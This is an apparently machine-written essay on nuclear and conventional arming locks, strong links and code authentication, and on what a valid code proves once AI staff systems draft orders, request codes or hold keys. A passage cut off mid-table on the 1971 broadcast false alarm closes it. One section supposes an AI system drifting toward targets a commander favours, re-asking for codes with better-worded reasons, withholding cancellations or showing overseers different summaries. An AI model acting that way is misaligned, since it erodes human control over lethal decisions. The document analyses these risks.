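# What cryptographic arming locks verify when AI systems sit in the chain of command

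## How an order reaches a weapon and what a code can prove

A cryptographic arming lock keeps a weapon from arming until the lock receives a valid code, which is any number, tag or signature that passes its check, regardless of who or what supplied it. The best-known examples are the permissive action links on American nuclear weapons. Armed forces have begun to use AI in staff systems, the software that does headquarters work such as planning, nominating targets, drafting orders and passing messages. A valid code may therefore arm a weapon for an order that software largely wrote. How much the code guarantees in that case depends on what it guaranteed before AI was involved.

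Everyday speech does not clearly separate authentication, authorization, intent and target correctness. Authentication checks that whoever or whatever made a message used a particular secret, and that nobody has altered the message since. Authorization is permission for a particular act from someone entitled to give it. Intent is a human's decision that the act should happen, made knowing what the act is. Target correctness means that the target is what the order assumes it is and that the force may lawfully strike it. Cryptography provides only authentication, so the other three have to come from the people and files further up the chain.

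### From nomination to release

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe American targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes who does what. For an air strike on an early-warning radar, an invented but ordinary case, the path looks roughly like this.

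| Step | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Intelligence analysts and targeteers | An electronic folder on the radar, then a place on the candidate target list |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies | An opinion on whether the site is what the folder describes |
| Validation and legal review | A target validation board; military lawyers advise | A place on the joint target list or the restricted list |
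| Aimpoint and choice of weapon | Targeteers and planners | Measured three-dimensional coordinates and a matching weapon |
| Approval | A targeting team ranks the targets; the joint force commander approves | An approved priority list |
| Drafting and transmission | Air operations center staff | A tasking order to the unit |
| Unit planning | Mission planners and intelligence specialists | A flight plan, weapon settings and a loaded aircraft |
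| Arming and release | The aircrew, then the weapon's own fuze | The strike |

Vetting is a limited check. The commander starts it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization, because vetting every target would strain the agencies, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Legal review depends on the target's file. In deliberate strikes, military lawyers review the compiled intelligence throughout the process, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. If the file describes a radar and the site is now something else, a careful lawyer can approve the wrong strike. Targets that turn up too late for the regular cycle go through a faster process, and planners may know less about them, according to the doctrine.

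The unit near the end of the chain can catch mistakes. Air Force doctrine makes units responsible for the validity and accuracy of the targeting information they receive. But it calls for an item-by-item check of coordinates, elevations and fuze instructions only when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails.

An arming lock would sit in the last row of the table, where the crew has its order and the bomb can't arm until a code arrives. An engineer could also put a code check on the tasking order, but that would protect a document, not the bomb. Either way, the people who choose the target have finished their work before anyone enters a code.

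AI systems can fill most of the rows above that one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a House measure on AI for operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target) and engagement recommendations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI, including the Maven Smart System, to propose, locate and rank targets in Iran, and to evaluate whether striking them is legal.

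### What the ordinary fuze already does

Even without a code, munitions have a physical safeguard, the safe-and-arm device in the fuze. It keeps the warhead from going off in storage, during handling, in the launch tube or too close to the crew. It blocks the explosive train, or the electrical energy that would set it off, until it detects the conditions of a real launch, such as the shock of firing and the spin of a shell. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, a briefing from the US Army's fuze division, Stephen Redington (2024) writes that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and that their warheads were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require that a fuze detect two independent launch conditions before arming.

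If each of two safeguards fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times, which is also the limit that the American design standard sets for a fuze arming before launch. The limit rises to one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the tube and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. The calculation does not hold if both safeguards depend on the same faulty part, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

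Fuze engineers are also strict about what counts as evidence of a launch. In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, Homesh Lalbahadur (2018) presented a proposed design at a conference of fuze engineers. The fuze would receive an intent-to-launch signal, register a second later that the missile's umbilical cable had disconnected, and then accept confirmation from the guidance processor that the missile had accelerated at 10 g for eight seconds. Lalbahadur states that this is not a valid arming environment and asks why. The answer choices include that the launch signal is an event, not an environment, and that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

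A code would run into both objections, because it is an event and a report from somewhere else. A code lock therefore can't replace the safe-and-arm device. But the safe-and-arm device wouldn't stop a thief who fires a stolen missile in the normal way, since the launch produces all the acceleration the fuze requires. The lock adds a barrier to people who can work the weapon but lack the secret.

### Code locks on conventional weapons

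There is little public evidence of such locks outside the nuclear arsenal, and nearly all of it concerns shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which governments fear losing to people who would shoot at airliners. Government Executive's *Cease Fire* (2003) described a "controllable enabler", a keypad lock embedded in the guidance electronics that keeps the missile from turning on without the code. Bob Sherman, a former US arms-control official, told the magazine that in the 1980s the Army had judged such devices too expensive to maintain, because teams of soldiers would have had to travel around Europe changing the codes. He said some people also worried about the effect on arms exports.

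Twelve years later, the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) found no missile of this type that appeared to have a secure control of this kind. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, had already promised to build launch controls into new designs as the technology became available to them. Building the electronics was probably easier than using and managing the codes. A Stinger operator trains to activate, track and fire the missile in 10 seconds, on a battery that lasts 45 seconds. That is too little time to get a code from headquarters, so the crew would have to unlock the missile earlier and keep it on standby, when anyone could fire it. Armies would also have to issue the codes, guard them and replace them as they expire. They already do this for the Stinger's friend-or-foe interrogator, whose codes last only a few days.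 But the interrogator just sounds a tone when it identifies a friendly aircraft, and does not stop the operator from firing.

The first confirmed case is Poland's Grom missile, a type Poland shipped to Georgia in 2007. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* reported that the Polish government had confirmed the missiles have "individual starting codes". How the codes work is not public. Investigators traced two launch tubes from eastern Ukraine to the Georgian shipment, and one appeared to have been fired, so it is unclear whether the lock can be bypassed.

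There is even less public evidence of code locks on other munitions. Rules from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales abroad, require two authorized people and lock-and-key procedures for the Javelin anti-tank missile, but the lock is on the storage building. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, discusses at length when a human "activates" a weapon but proposes no code for doing it. Some bombs or cruise missiles may have secret locks, but on the public record the crew in the radar strike would enter no cryptographic code, so a lock at that point is only a proposal.

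### One check, worked through

Suppose the bomb did have one. The lock and the headquarters that issues codes share a secret key K, 128 random bits that a technician loaded into both. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The lock generates a random number N that it has never used before. This is the challenge.
2. The crew sends N to headquarters.
3. Headquarters writes a message m, say "arm weapon 4471, valid until 0600", and computes a tag t = MAC(K, N, m). MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that turns the key, the challenge and the message into a short string that nobody can predict without K.
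4. The lock receives m and t, computes MAC(K, N, m) for itself, and compares. If the two tags match, it lets the weapon arm.

If an enemy changes one character of m on the way, the tags no longer match. Replaying today's tag tomorrow also fails, because N will be different.

Someone without K can only guess. A single guess at a tag of n bits succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 32 bits that is one chance in 4,294,967,296, and if the lock shuts down after ten wrong tries, the guesser's total chance is about one in 430 million. With 64 bits and no limit on tries, a guesser making a thousand attempts a second would need about 585 million years on average. A six-digit keypad number gives one chance in a million per try, so its security depends heavily on the limit on tries. These odds assume that the function has no hidden weakness and that K has not leaked.

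A digital signature does the same job with a pair of keys. Headquarters signs with a private key, and the lock holds only the matching public key, so taking the bomb apart doesn't help an enemy forge an order. With a shared key K, an enemy who extracted it from one weapon could make valid tags for every weapon that uses it.

When the lock accepts, these things follow:

- Something with access to K computed the tag.
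- The message that arrived is the message that went into the tag.
- The computation happened after the lock issued N, so the tag is fresh.

A valid tag does not prove that a person was involved, that the person had the right to give the order or read it first, or that there is still a radar at the coordinates. Freshness applies only to the tag, which may be a minute old while the photograph in the target folder is from last year. The message in this example does not mention the radar. A designer could add the coordinates to m, and the tag would then protect them from alteration, whether or not they are correct.

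### What "A says s" means

Computer scientists have a compact notation for the step from a key to a person. Martín Abadi (1998), in *Two Facets of Authentication*, gives two axioms from the logic of access control. They apply to any channel, and a key is one kind of channel. For a key K and a principal A, who may be a person or an office, they read:

- If A says that K speaks for A, then K speaks for A.
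- If K speaks for A, and K says s, then A says s.

"Says" is a technical term here: K says s when s passes the check under K. Let A be the joint force commander and s the statement "weapon 4471 may arm". The lock's reasoning is then:

> K says s. (The tag matched.)
> K speaks for A. (An assumption.)
> Therefore A says s.

The assumption that K speaks for A cannot be derived by calculation. A cannot establish it by vouching for K, because the lock would have to receive A's word through a channel that already speaks for A, and the channel's link to A would also have to be established. The regress ends with a technician loading a key into a device on someone's instructions.

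In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Cryptography and Evidence*, Michael Roe found a gap of this sort in X.509, the international standard for certificates that link public keys to their owners. Showing that a chain of certificates leads to the right key requires assuming that each certificate still reflects its issuer's current belief and that each issuer is fit to vouch for the next key. The standard did not mention checking the issuers' fitness. In 1988 Roe published an attack that used this omission. Anyone with a genuine certificate could pose as an issuer and certify a false key in another person's name, and every signature in the resulting chain would still be mathematically correct.

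If K does speak for A, Abadi interprets "A says s" to mean that A is responsible for s, in that A's authority backs it. Credit for producing s is a separate matter. A file server must check whose authority backs a request to delete a file, while a contest judge needs to know who found the answer. One of Abadi's example protocols is good enough for the file server but not for the contest, and it stays good enough for the file server if A gives the signing key to a delegate. An arming lock, like the file server, checks authority. If an aide or a program uses the commander's key, the logic still yields "A says s", even though A may never have seen s.

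No axiom lets us infer "A meant s" from "A says s". One could add the premise "whatever A says, A means", but that is a claim about how an office works and whether its people read the messages sent under its key, so the only way to test it is to examine the office.

The step to "s is right" is partly sound. A commander with the proper authority can make "weapon 4471 may arm" true by saying it, much as an umpire makes a batter out, but can't make "the building at these coordinates is a radar station" true that way. So authentication, together with a correct assumption about who holds authority, can amount to authorization, but it does nothing to make the target correct, whatever A's rank.

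The evidence still has value. Roe argues that a signature service proves it was invoked. People then build systems that should invoke it only when some more interesting event has happened, such as a user deciding to place an order. In a well-built system, a signature is therefore a strong indication of the decision behind it, though an accident can always produce one without the other.

The weak point is the program between the person and the key. In Roe's account, a program combines its user's intent with that of the people who wrote it, and a signature identifies only an endpoint that mixes hardware, software and user. A protected module keeps the key secret, but a malicious program can still send the module something to sign that the user does not want signed. Roe's remedy is to give the module its own display and means of confirmation, so that the user sees the real text before approving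 it. This works against a falsified screen but does little for a commander who reads an accurate display of an order based on a mistaken folder, or who confirms without reading.

### Drift, and four places for an AI system

Drift is a less conspicuous problem than a malicious program. It is the gradual departure of an organization's or AI system's actions from what its human principals want, without open disobedience. Suppose a staff system adjusts its target nominations to match whatever the commander approved last month. It nominates radars first, then the power lines that feed them, and by autumn the substation that also feeds a town. The board approves every order, and every code is valid. The arming lock doesn't prevent this because it only keeps out people who lack the key, and everyone involved has it.

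How much a lock constrains an AI system depends on the AI's position relative to the key holder, the person or system that can produce valid codes.

If the AI system only drafts the order, it writes s but never handles K, and a human key holder can refuse. This is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on the human's grounds for refusing. If the same software also assembled the target folder, the human is checking the order against evidence that the system itself compiled.

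An AI system may request the code. It then chooses when to ask and what reasons to give, though it still cannot compute a tag. A refusal does little to stop it, since it can ask again with a better-worded reason. The lock's protection then depends largely on how strict the key holder remains after dozens of requests in a day.

An AI system may relay the message between headquarters and the crew. Cryptography helps most in this role, because the tag reveals any change to the message and the challenge blocks replays. The system can still delay an order or fail to deliver a cancellation. If it also controls the displays, it can show headquarters and the crew different summaries of the same valid message.

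The AI system may instead hold the key itself. It is then the delegate in Abadi's protocol, and under the assumption "K speaks for A", whatever it sends carries the commander's authority and every tag it makes will verify. The lock still stops outsiders, but it does not limit the system.

In an interview with Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain", the sequence that ends in an attack, from AI "controlling the kill chain". Robert Work's principles for CNAS similarly allow only humans to decide to start such a sequence, though a weapon may then finish it without further oversight. A system that holds the key and can issue codes unprompted clearly controls the kill chain in Deptula's sense and violates Work's principle. For the other three positions, the answer depends on whether the human key holder considers each request or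 approves it reflexively, and the tag is equally valid in both cases.

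## The code lock and the intent signal on American nuclear weapons

Many American nuclear weapons have two devices that block a detonation until a particular signal arrives. The permissive action link, or PAL, is a code lock that prevents unauthorized people from using the weapon. The strong link is a switch that prevents accidental detonation, for example when a crash or fire sends stray current through the wiring. It unlocks only on a fixed pattern of pulses, which engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory that developed the switch, describe as communicating intent. The two devices are easy to confuse because each unlocks on the right sequence of symbols, but only the PAL depends on keeping its sequence secret.

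### Allies, thieves and troops

In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and it stationed many of them with allied forces. American law left the decision to use them to the president, but physical control was weaker. In an often-told account from around 1960, American inspectors found aircraft on alert at allied airfields in Germany and Turkey with usable nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot took off on his own, and Harold Agnew, a physicist who later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

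In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists four groups that the locks had to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for the locks. Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, and in 1974 the army and air force of one country apparently faced off over American weapons on its soil. Theft was mostly a concern in wartime, when Soviet-bloc troops, including special forces, might overrun a base before the Americans could use or evacuate its weapons (Bellovin, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

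The locks were also meant to guard against American troops. A declassified passage that Bellovin found in the papers behind Kennedy's order recommends the devices as "protection against individual psychotics" and as a deterrent to unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. The worry extended to senior officers. Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and a general who served under him later recalled fearing that Power was unstable and could launch the force.

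The armed forces resisted the locks because they resented the suggestion that their people couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy, thought him too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front, where a captured bomb would be much less useful to the enemy. But in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no PAL. According to Bellovin's slides, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

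### Guessing the code

The earliest locks were dials. Some blocked an electrical circuit, and others only kept people away from the controls. Later versions let two people each hold part of the combination. Electromechanical switches followed. Crews set them with a portable unit or from the cockpit, and later models limited the number of wrong codes. The last column of the table gives the chance that a thief who tries five different codes finds a randomly chosen one. The five tries are an assumption, since the real limits are not public.

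| Lock | Code | Limit on wrong codes | Chance in five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | None reported | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000 |
| Category A | 4 digits | None reported | 1 in 2,000 |
| Category B | 4 digits | On later models | 1 in 2,000 |
| Category C | 6 digits | Yes | 1 in 200,000 |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Yes | About 1 in 33,000 if six codes work |
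| Category F | 12 digits | Yes, and the weapon disables itself | 1 in 200 billion |

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so a thief who gets five tries and never repeats a guess has a one in 200,000 chance of finding the right one. Without a limit on tries, a machine entering one code a second would get through all of them in less than twelve days. The category D lock allowed up to six arming codes, so that one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons. The extra codes make a lucky guess up to six times as likely.

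Limiting code attempts helps only if nobody can bypass the lock. Engineers realized early that someone could wire around the first PALs, so they put later ones deep inside the weapon to make them harder to bypass. The newest PALs permanently disable the weapon if someone tampers with it or enters too many wrong codes.

It is unclear how much cryptography permissive action links (PALs) use. After years of collecting the public record, Bellovin wrote that he still knew nothing definite about how they work. He found no sign that they check digital signatures. Engineers built a prototype that used public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the military did not deploy it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that permit authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, so the definition includes measures that only delay it.

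### The eight zeros

All of these odds hold only if the code is random and stays secret. For years, that may not have been true of the Minuteman missiles, which stand in silos in the United States.

Strategic Air Command also put coded switches on its missiles in the United States. According to Bellovin, these were a technical control on the launch crews, not on allies or on senior officers, who had access to the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became an expert on nuclear safety, said that the command set all the codes to 00000000 because it feared they would not reach the crews in a war. By his account, crews followed a launch checklist that included confirming the zeros, and this went on until 1977. If he is right, the switches did not restrain the crews, who had the code in their checklist, whereas a random eight-digit code would have given them one chance in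 100 million per guess.

The Air Force disputed this. In a reply that became public in 2014, it told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, and it named Blair as the source of the claim. The Air Force plainly meant this as a denial, but taken literally, the two statements could both be true, because Blair was describing how the switches were set on ordinary days, when nobody enabled a missile. Blair's account rests largely on his own word as someone who had worked in the launch centers. Bellovin accepts it and writes that crews got real codes after Blair went to Congress.

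Blair's story is plausible because the motive was real. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes what insiders call the "always/never" rule: the weapon must always work when the president orders it and never go off otherwise. A code lock helps with "never" but makes "always" harder to guarantee, since the code may fail to arrive. In the 2025 exchange that Bellovin joined, the security engineer Jon Callas defended the zeros by arguing that availability was the one thing the system couldn't do without. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* gives evidence of this attitude that doesn't depend on Blair. In the late 1950s, when Sandia engineers wanted to add a flight sensor to missile warheads as a safety measure, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability.

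### Why a bomb needed a sign of intent

A perfect PAL code would not have solved the problem facing Sandia's safety engineers. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute, and Weaver writes that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch, happened to be on "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later called it a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" and pointed out that crews had flown other weapons with the same switch on "arm" because of shorted wires or human error.

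The switch was weak because a small motor moved it when 28 volts arrived from the aircraft, and a broken aircraft has many loose wires that might carry that voltage. Flight sensors cannot distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one, because the bomb falls in much the same way in both cases. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives this as the reason for adding a signal from the crew.

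In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia began burning and crushing weapon parts to see how they failed. Circuit boards melted and shorted in unexpected places, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact. The group displayed the results in a "burned board room" for managers and Pentagon visitors. The group's design, which the laboratory still uses, surrounds the parts essential to a detonation with a barrier against electrical energy. Arming signals can pass through the barrier only at gates called strong links. The barrier also encloses weak links, which are parts that the weapon can't work without and that fail in a fire before the barrier does.

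The target came from a 1968 standard by Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. That rate is too low to measure by crashing bombs. So the engineers used two strong links, each with a goal of failing less than once in a thousand accidents, and multiplied the two rates, as fuze designers do. As with fuzes, this works only if the links fail independently. According to Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, Sandia tries to have different designers produce the two links, on different principles, and gives them unrelated patterns. In 1990, more than two decades after the change was first recommended, only half the stockpile had it.

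### Building the pattern

The pattern is called a unique signal. In modern weapons it consists of 24 events, each of one of two types, A or B, which may be short and long pulses. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze with 24 forks and no way back:

1. An event reaches the strong link, which compares it with the next position in a pattern that manufacturers have cut into steel teeth.
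2. If the event is right, the mechanism advances one position.
3. If it is wrong, the mechanism locks in the safe state, and no further pulses can open it.
4. After 24 right events in a row, the switch closes and arming signals can pass.

In the early 1970s some engineers had the simpler idea of reserving one electrical waveform for arming and forbidding everyone to build it into any other device. That would have meant checking every component in the weapon system, in every kind of accident, and the engineers couldn't find a waveform that no designer would ever want. So the later design relies entirely on the order of the As and Bs for safety, since an accident can easily produce either one.

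If accidents behaved like coin tosses, any pattern of 24 events would have one chance in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. They don't, because the layout of cables and boards favors some faults over others, in ways that nobody can work out in advance. Spray and Cooper show how much this matters with a bad pattern, 23 A's followed by one B. Coin tosses would produce it once in 16.8 million tries. But suppose a fault produces A's 23 times out of 24. Then the probability is

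> (23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

or about one in 64. The remedy is to use 12 A's and 12 B's. If p is the chance of an A, the pattern then has probability p¹²(1 − p)¹², which is largest at p = 1/2. Any bias in the fault now makes the pattern less likely.

Equal numbers aren't enough, because ABABAB… also has 12 of each. A live wire swinging between two contacts could produce exactly that, and once it had started on the right foot it would never make a mistake. So the designers also balance the pairs. A sequence of 24 events has 23 neighboring pairs, and a good pattern contains AA, AB, BA and BB as equally as possible, for example 6, 6, 5 and 6 times. The most dangerous fault whose next event depends only on the last one would match these proportions. After an A, it would produce an A or a B with equal chance. After a B, it would produce an A 5 times in 11 and a B 6 times in 11. Given the right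 first event, it completes the pattern with probability

> (6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 8 million, the figure that Cooper gives for the modern intent pattern. A fair coin would supply the other 23 events once in 8.4 million tries. Even the worst fault of this kind does hardly better than a coin.

Spray and Cooper caution that the calculation is a way of comparing patterns and that real accidents may be worse. A fault might repeat a longer cycle, such as ABBA, which passes both tests of balance. The designers therefore also reject patterns that have more than four equal events in a row, repeat themselves, or read the same from either end. They also chose a length that leaves a margin. If an unrecognized weakness made the pattern a thousand times easier to produce, the chance of producing it by accident would be about one in 8,000, which still meets the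 goal of one in a thousand for a single strong link.

### Ways to lose the protection

The numbers hold only if the 24 events reach the switch one at a time. Cooper explains this with a roulette wheel. If the wheel has a sector for every possible pattern and is biased toward the arming sector, one spin may be enough to land on it, and nobody can put a limit on the risk without inspecting the wheel. If the wheel instead has only two sectors, A and B, and is spun 24 times, a bias toward A makes the right result more likely on the twelve spins that need an A but less likely on the twelve that need a B.

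If a computer sent the whole pattern in one message, a single misdirected message could open the switch. Sandia's rules therefore require a separate message for each event in the pattern and forbid any equipment along the way to store the pattern or count the events. That equipment then needs no special testing for crashes and fires, because it holds nothing that an accident could release.

Designers have broken these rules for convenience. An older switch used a pattern of 47 events. To spare the crew from typing 47 symbols under pressure, one system let them enter eight characters, which software expanded into the full pattern. That reduced about 140 trillion possible sequences to about 4.3 billion. The software also had to contain information about how the pattern was arranged, so it filtered out many of the wrong sequences that would have locked the switch. In a worse design, with five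 keystrokes, Cooper found that the software used only whether each digit was odd or even, so 3,125 of the 100,000 possible entries, or one in 32, could have operated both strong links.

In another case, contractors tried to add safety with software that ran 429 tests before it passed on the signal. They calculated the chance of passing all the tests by accident as 2⁻⁴²⁹, a decimal point followed by 129 zeros and a 7. But every test reported its result through the same bit in the computer, so if that bit stuck in the "passed" position, all 429 would pass, an extreme form of common-cause failure. Some of these mistakes went unnoticed because the software was so complex.

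### What "intent" means to a strong link

Cooper's glossary defines intent as "an unambiguous human-initiated sequence of events" that follows authorization and signifies that the crew can prepare the weapon for arming. The term refers to the sequence rather than to a person's decision. The strong link tests the order of the pulses but cannot detect whether a human started them. If a program has the pattern and sends the 24 events correctly, the switch opens just as it would for a crew.

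Machines already send such patterns routinely. One of the two strong links normally responds to the weapon's flight path, and the Department of Defense explains that a sensing unit often stores the pattern for that switch and sends it when the flight appears correct. Spray and Cooper also describe an aircraft weapon that stores the crew's own pattern in a memory and sends it to the strong link only after release, so that the crew can change its mind and erase the pattern on the way home. The pulses that open the switch therefore come from the memory, and they show only that someone entered the pattern earlier and nobody has erased it since.

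The pattern is also usually unclassified, and it never changes. Unlike a password, it doesn't need to be secret, because it protects against accidents such as lightning strikes rather than deliberate misuse. Spray and Cooper make the same distinction about the seals and covers on the crew's controls, which are meant to stop a "friendly fiddler", someone who plays with switches out of boredom, but are no defense against a determined adversary. The PAL, the guards and the fences are there to keep adversaries out.

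The requirement for a human comes from the design of the controls. Spray and Cooper recommend keeping the pattern outside the weapon system, on something like a memory key that a crew member has to insert by hand. The Department of Defense states that the intent pattern can't be stored in the weapon and that a human must enter it. Like governments' commitments to keep a human in nuclear decisions, this is a rule about how people build and operate the equipment. The strong link can't enforce it. If someone connected a staff system to the reader in place of the memory key, they would break the rule, but the switch would still work normally.

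None of this is a defect in the strong link. After Goldsboro, its designers wanted a way to tell whether a weapon was in an accident, and the strong link does that with high confidence, although the word "intent" suggests it does more.

### Three checks before a launch

Before a strong link opens, an order has to reach the crew. The president identifies himself with codes on a small card. According to Bellovin, Jimmy Carter's codes were once sent to the cleaners, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after he was shot. Crews receive the president's decision as a short coded order called an emergency action message. Three separate things then have to happen, though popular accounts often describe them as a single turn of a key.

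The crew first checks that the order is authentic. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers open a safe with two locks, so neither can open it alone. They take out a sealed authenticator, an envelope containing a code, and compare this code with the one in the message. A match shows that the sender had access to the right codes.

Then the two officers have to agree that the message is valid and turn their launch keys together, and a crew in another launch center has to do the same. This follows the two-person rule, under which the Department of Defense requires at least two certified people for access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. Nobody asks the officers whether the attack is justified, and they have no information from which to judge.

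Finally, the weapon has to be unlocked. A missile crew needs a launch code from outside, and a bomber crew needs one for the circuit that prepares its bombs for arming. On an American missile submarine, the crew needs a key kept in a safe on board, and the combination arrives with the order.

Any of these checks can succeed without the others. Two officers who conspire can turn their keys without an order, but the missing launch code should prevent a launch. The coded switches were meant for this case, though if Blair is right that the codes were set to all zeros, they would not have stopped such a launch. An officer can also refuse a genuine order, withholding agreement even though the code would work. Someone with a stolen PAL code can unlock a bomb without an order or a partner.

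Two-person control has failed outside the military when both people were coerced. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) opens with two robberies. In 1983 a gang broke into a warehouse near Heathrow Airport and poured an accelerant over the two guards who held the keys and combinations to the vault, until they gave in. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank officials hostage. The officials went to work the next day, stayed until their colleagues had left, and let the robbers into the vault with their own keys. The bank lost £26.5 million. In both cases, both key holders used genuine keys against their will. Two-person control works best against one person acting alone. It is weaker against someone who can threaten both people, and two people who read the same false message can make the same mistake.

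### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to become a Minuteman launch officer. The course taught him how to tell a valid launch order from a false one, and he asked how he could know that a valid order came from a sane president.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. He said he wasn't refusing to carry out orders and only wanted to hear what safeguards existed at the top. The Air Force answered that this went beyond what a launch officer needed to know. He replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show the leadership the service expected. He appealed and lost, left the Air Force, and became a truck driver.

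None of the three checks addresses his question. The sealed authenticator connects the message to the president's codes, the second officer confirms the match, and the launch code unlocks the missile. All of this works as usual if the president is deluded or drunk, or has misunderstood a warning. Kennedy's advisers had recommended the locks as protection against psychotics among the people holding the weapons. The locks give that protection by moving control up to whoever issues the codes. The president is by policy the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, and no code ranks above the president's own. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American nuclear controls concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives authorization.

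The Air Force treated Hering badly, but it had an argument against letting launch crews judge the president's orders for themselves. A launch officer sits underground with a short message and a few minutes, and has no way to examine the president's state of mind. If every crew made its own judgment, some would refuse a proper order, and an enemy might come to count on that. But this is a reason to put the check closer to the decision, where someone can see the president and the evidence. Hering had asked whether such a check existed, and the Air Force told him he had no need to know, which left his question unanswered.

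The United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people": the military, the KGB and a political officer. On Britain's missile submarines, the crew authenticates a launch order and several people have to act together, but if they agree to launch, they don't need a code from outside to unlock the missiles. The Royal Navy had objected to such locks, arguing that they would suggest its senior officers might defy orders.

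British submarines also work without an outside code for a practical reason. They have to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government, when there may be nobody left to send a code. American submarines worked without one for decades too, but the Navy had added one by 1997. Each British submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe, with instructions on whether to retaliate. The captain opens it only after concluding that the government is gone, by which time the prime minister will probably be dead.

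## The correctly coded false alarm of 20 February 1971

On the morning of Saturday, 20 February 1971, American radio and television stations received an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting because of a national emergency. It carried the right code word for the day, but nobody had meant to send it. The order came through the Emergency Broadcast System, which the government had set up in 1963 to warn the public of an attack and to put the president on the air at five minutes' notice. Like Major Hering's launch crews, the stations had only a short message and a sealed code to check it against, although their order had nothing to do with launching weapons.

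### The wrong tape

A national alert would start at the National Warning Center, an Army civil-defense office inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. An operator there could take over the teletype lines of the two big news agencies, the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI), and print a message in newsrooms across the country. According to Broadcasting's *The EBS fiasco* (1971), about 2,800 stations had permission to stay on the air in an emergency. The rest had to go off the air after telling their audiences to tune to one of those stations.

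The center tested the lines every Saturday morning and Sunday evening. For each test, the operator fed punched paper tape into a machine. The tape for a real alert lay next to the test tape (Hoffbeck, 2020). On 20 February W. S. Eberhart, a civilian clerk with 15 years at the center, picked up the real-alert tape by mistake. He said afterwards that he couldn't imagine how he had done it.

Stations checked alerts against a list of code words. Every three months, each station received a sealed envelope with two code words for each of the next 90 days, one for starting an alert and one for ending it. For 20 February they were "hatefulness" and "impish".

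Eberhart's tape was ready to send and printed "hatefulness" along with the date, so someone must have punched the day's word into it beforehand. If Eberhart had needed to look up the word and type it, he would have had another chance to notice his mistake. Instead, choosing the tape also authenticated the message. Sandia's rule that the arming pattern must not be stored on its way to a strong link guards against the same kind of accident.

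The text described the alert as "directed by the President". In Abadi's terms, the code word "spoke for" the president. But when asked, an aide in the White House press office said that "nothing has come from the President", according to an AP report in The Michigan Daily, *False alarm hits nation* (1971).

### Forty minutes

Two accounts from Chicago describe the morning in detail. Broadcasting printed the log of WGN, the city's main emergency station. Flawn Williams, who was working at Channel 44, a small television station, told his story almost fifty years later. The table converts their times to Eastern time.

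| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | The weekly test is due |
| 9:33 | The Warning Center sends the real alert with the word "hatefulness" |
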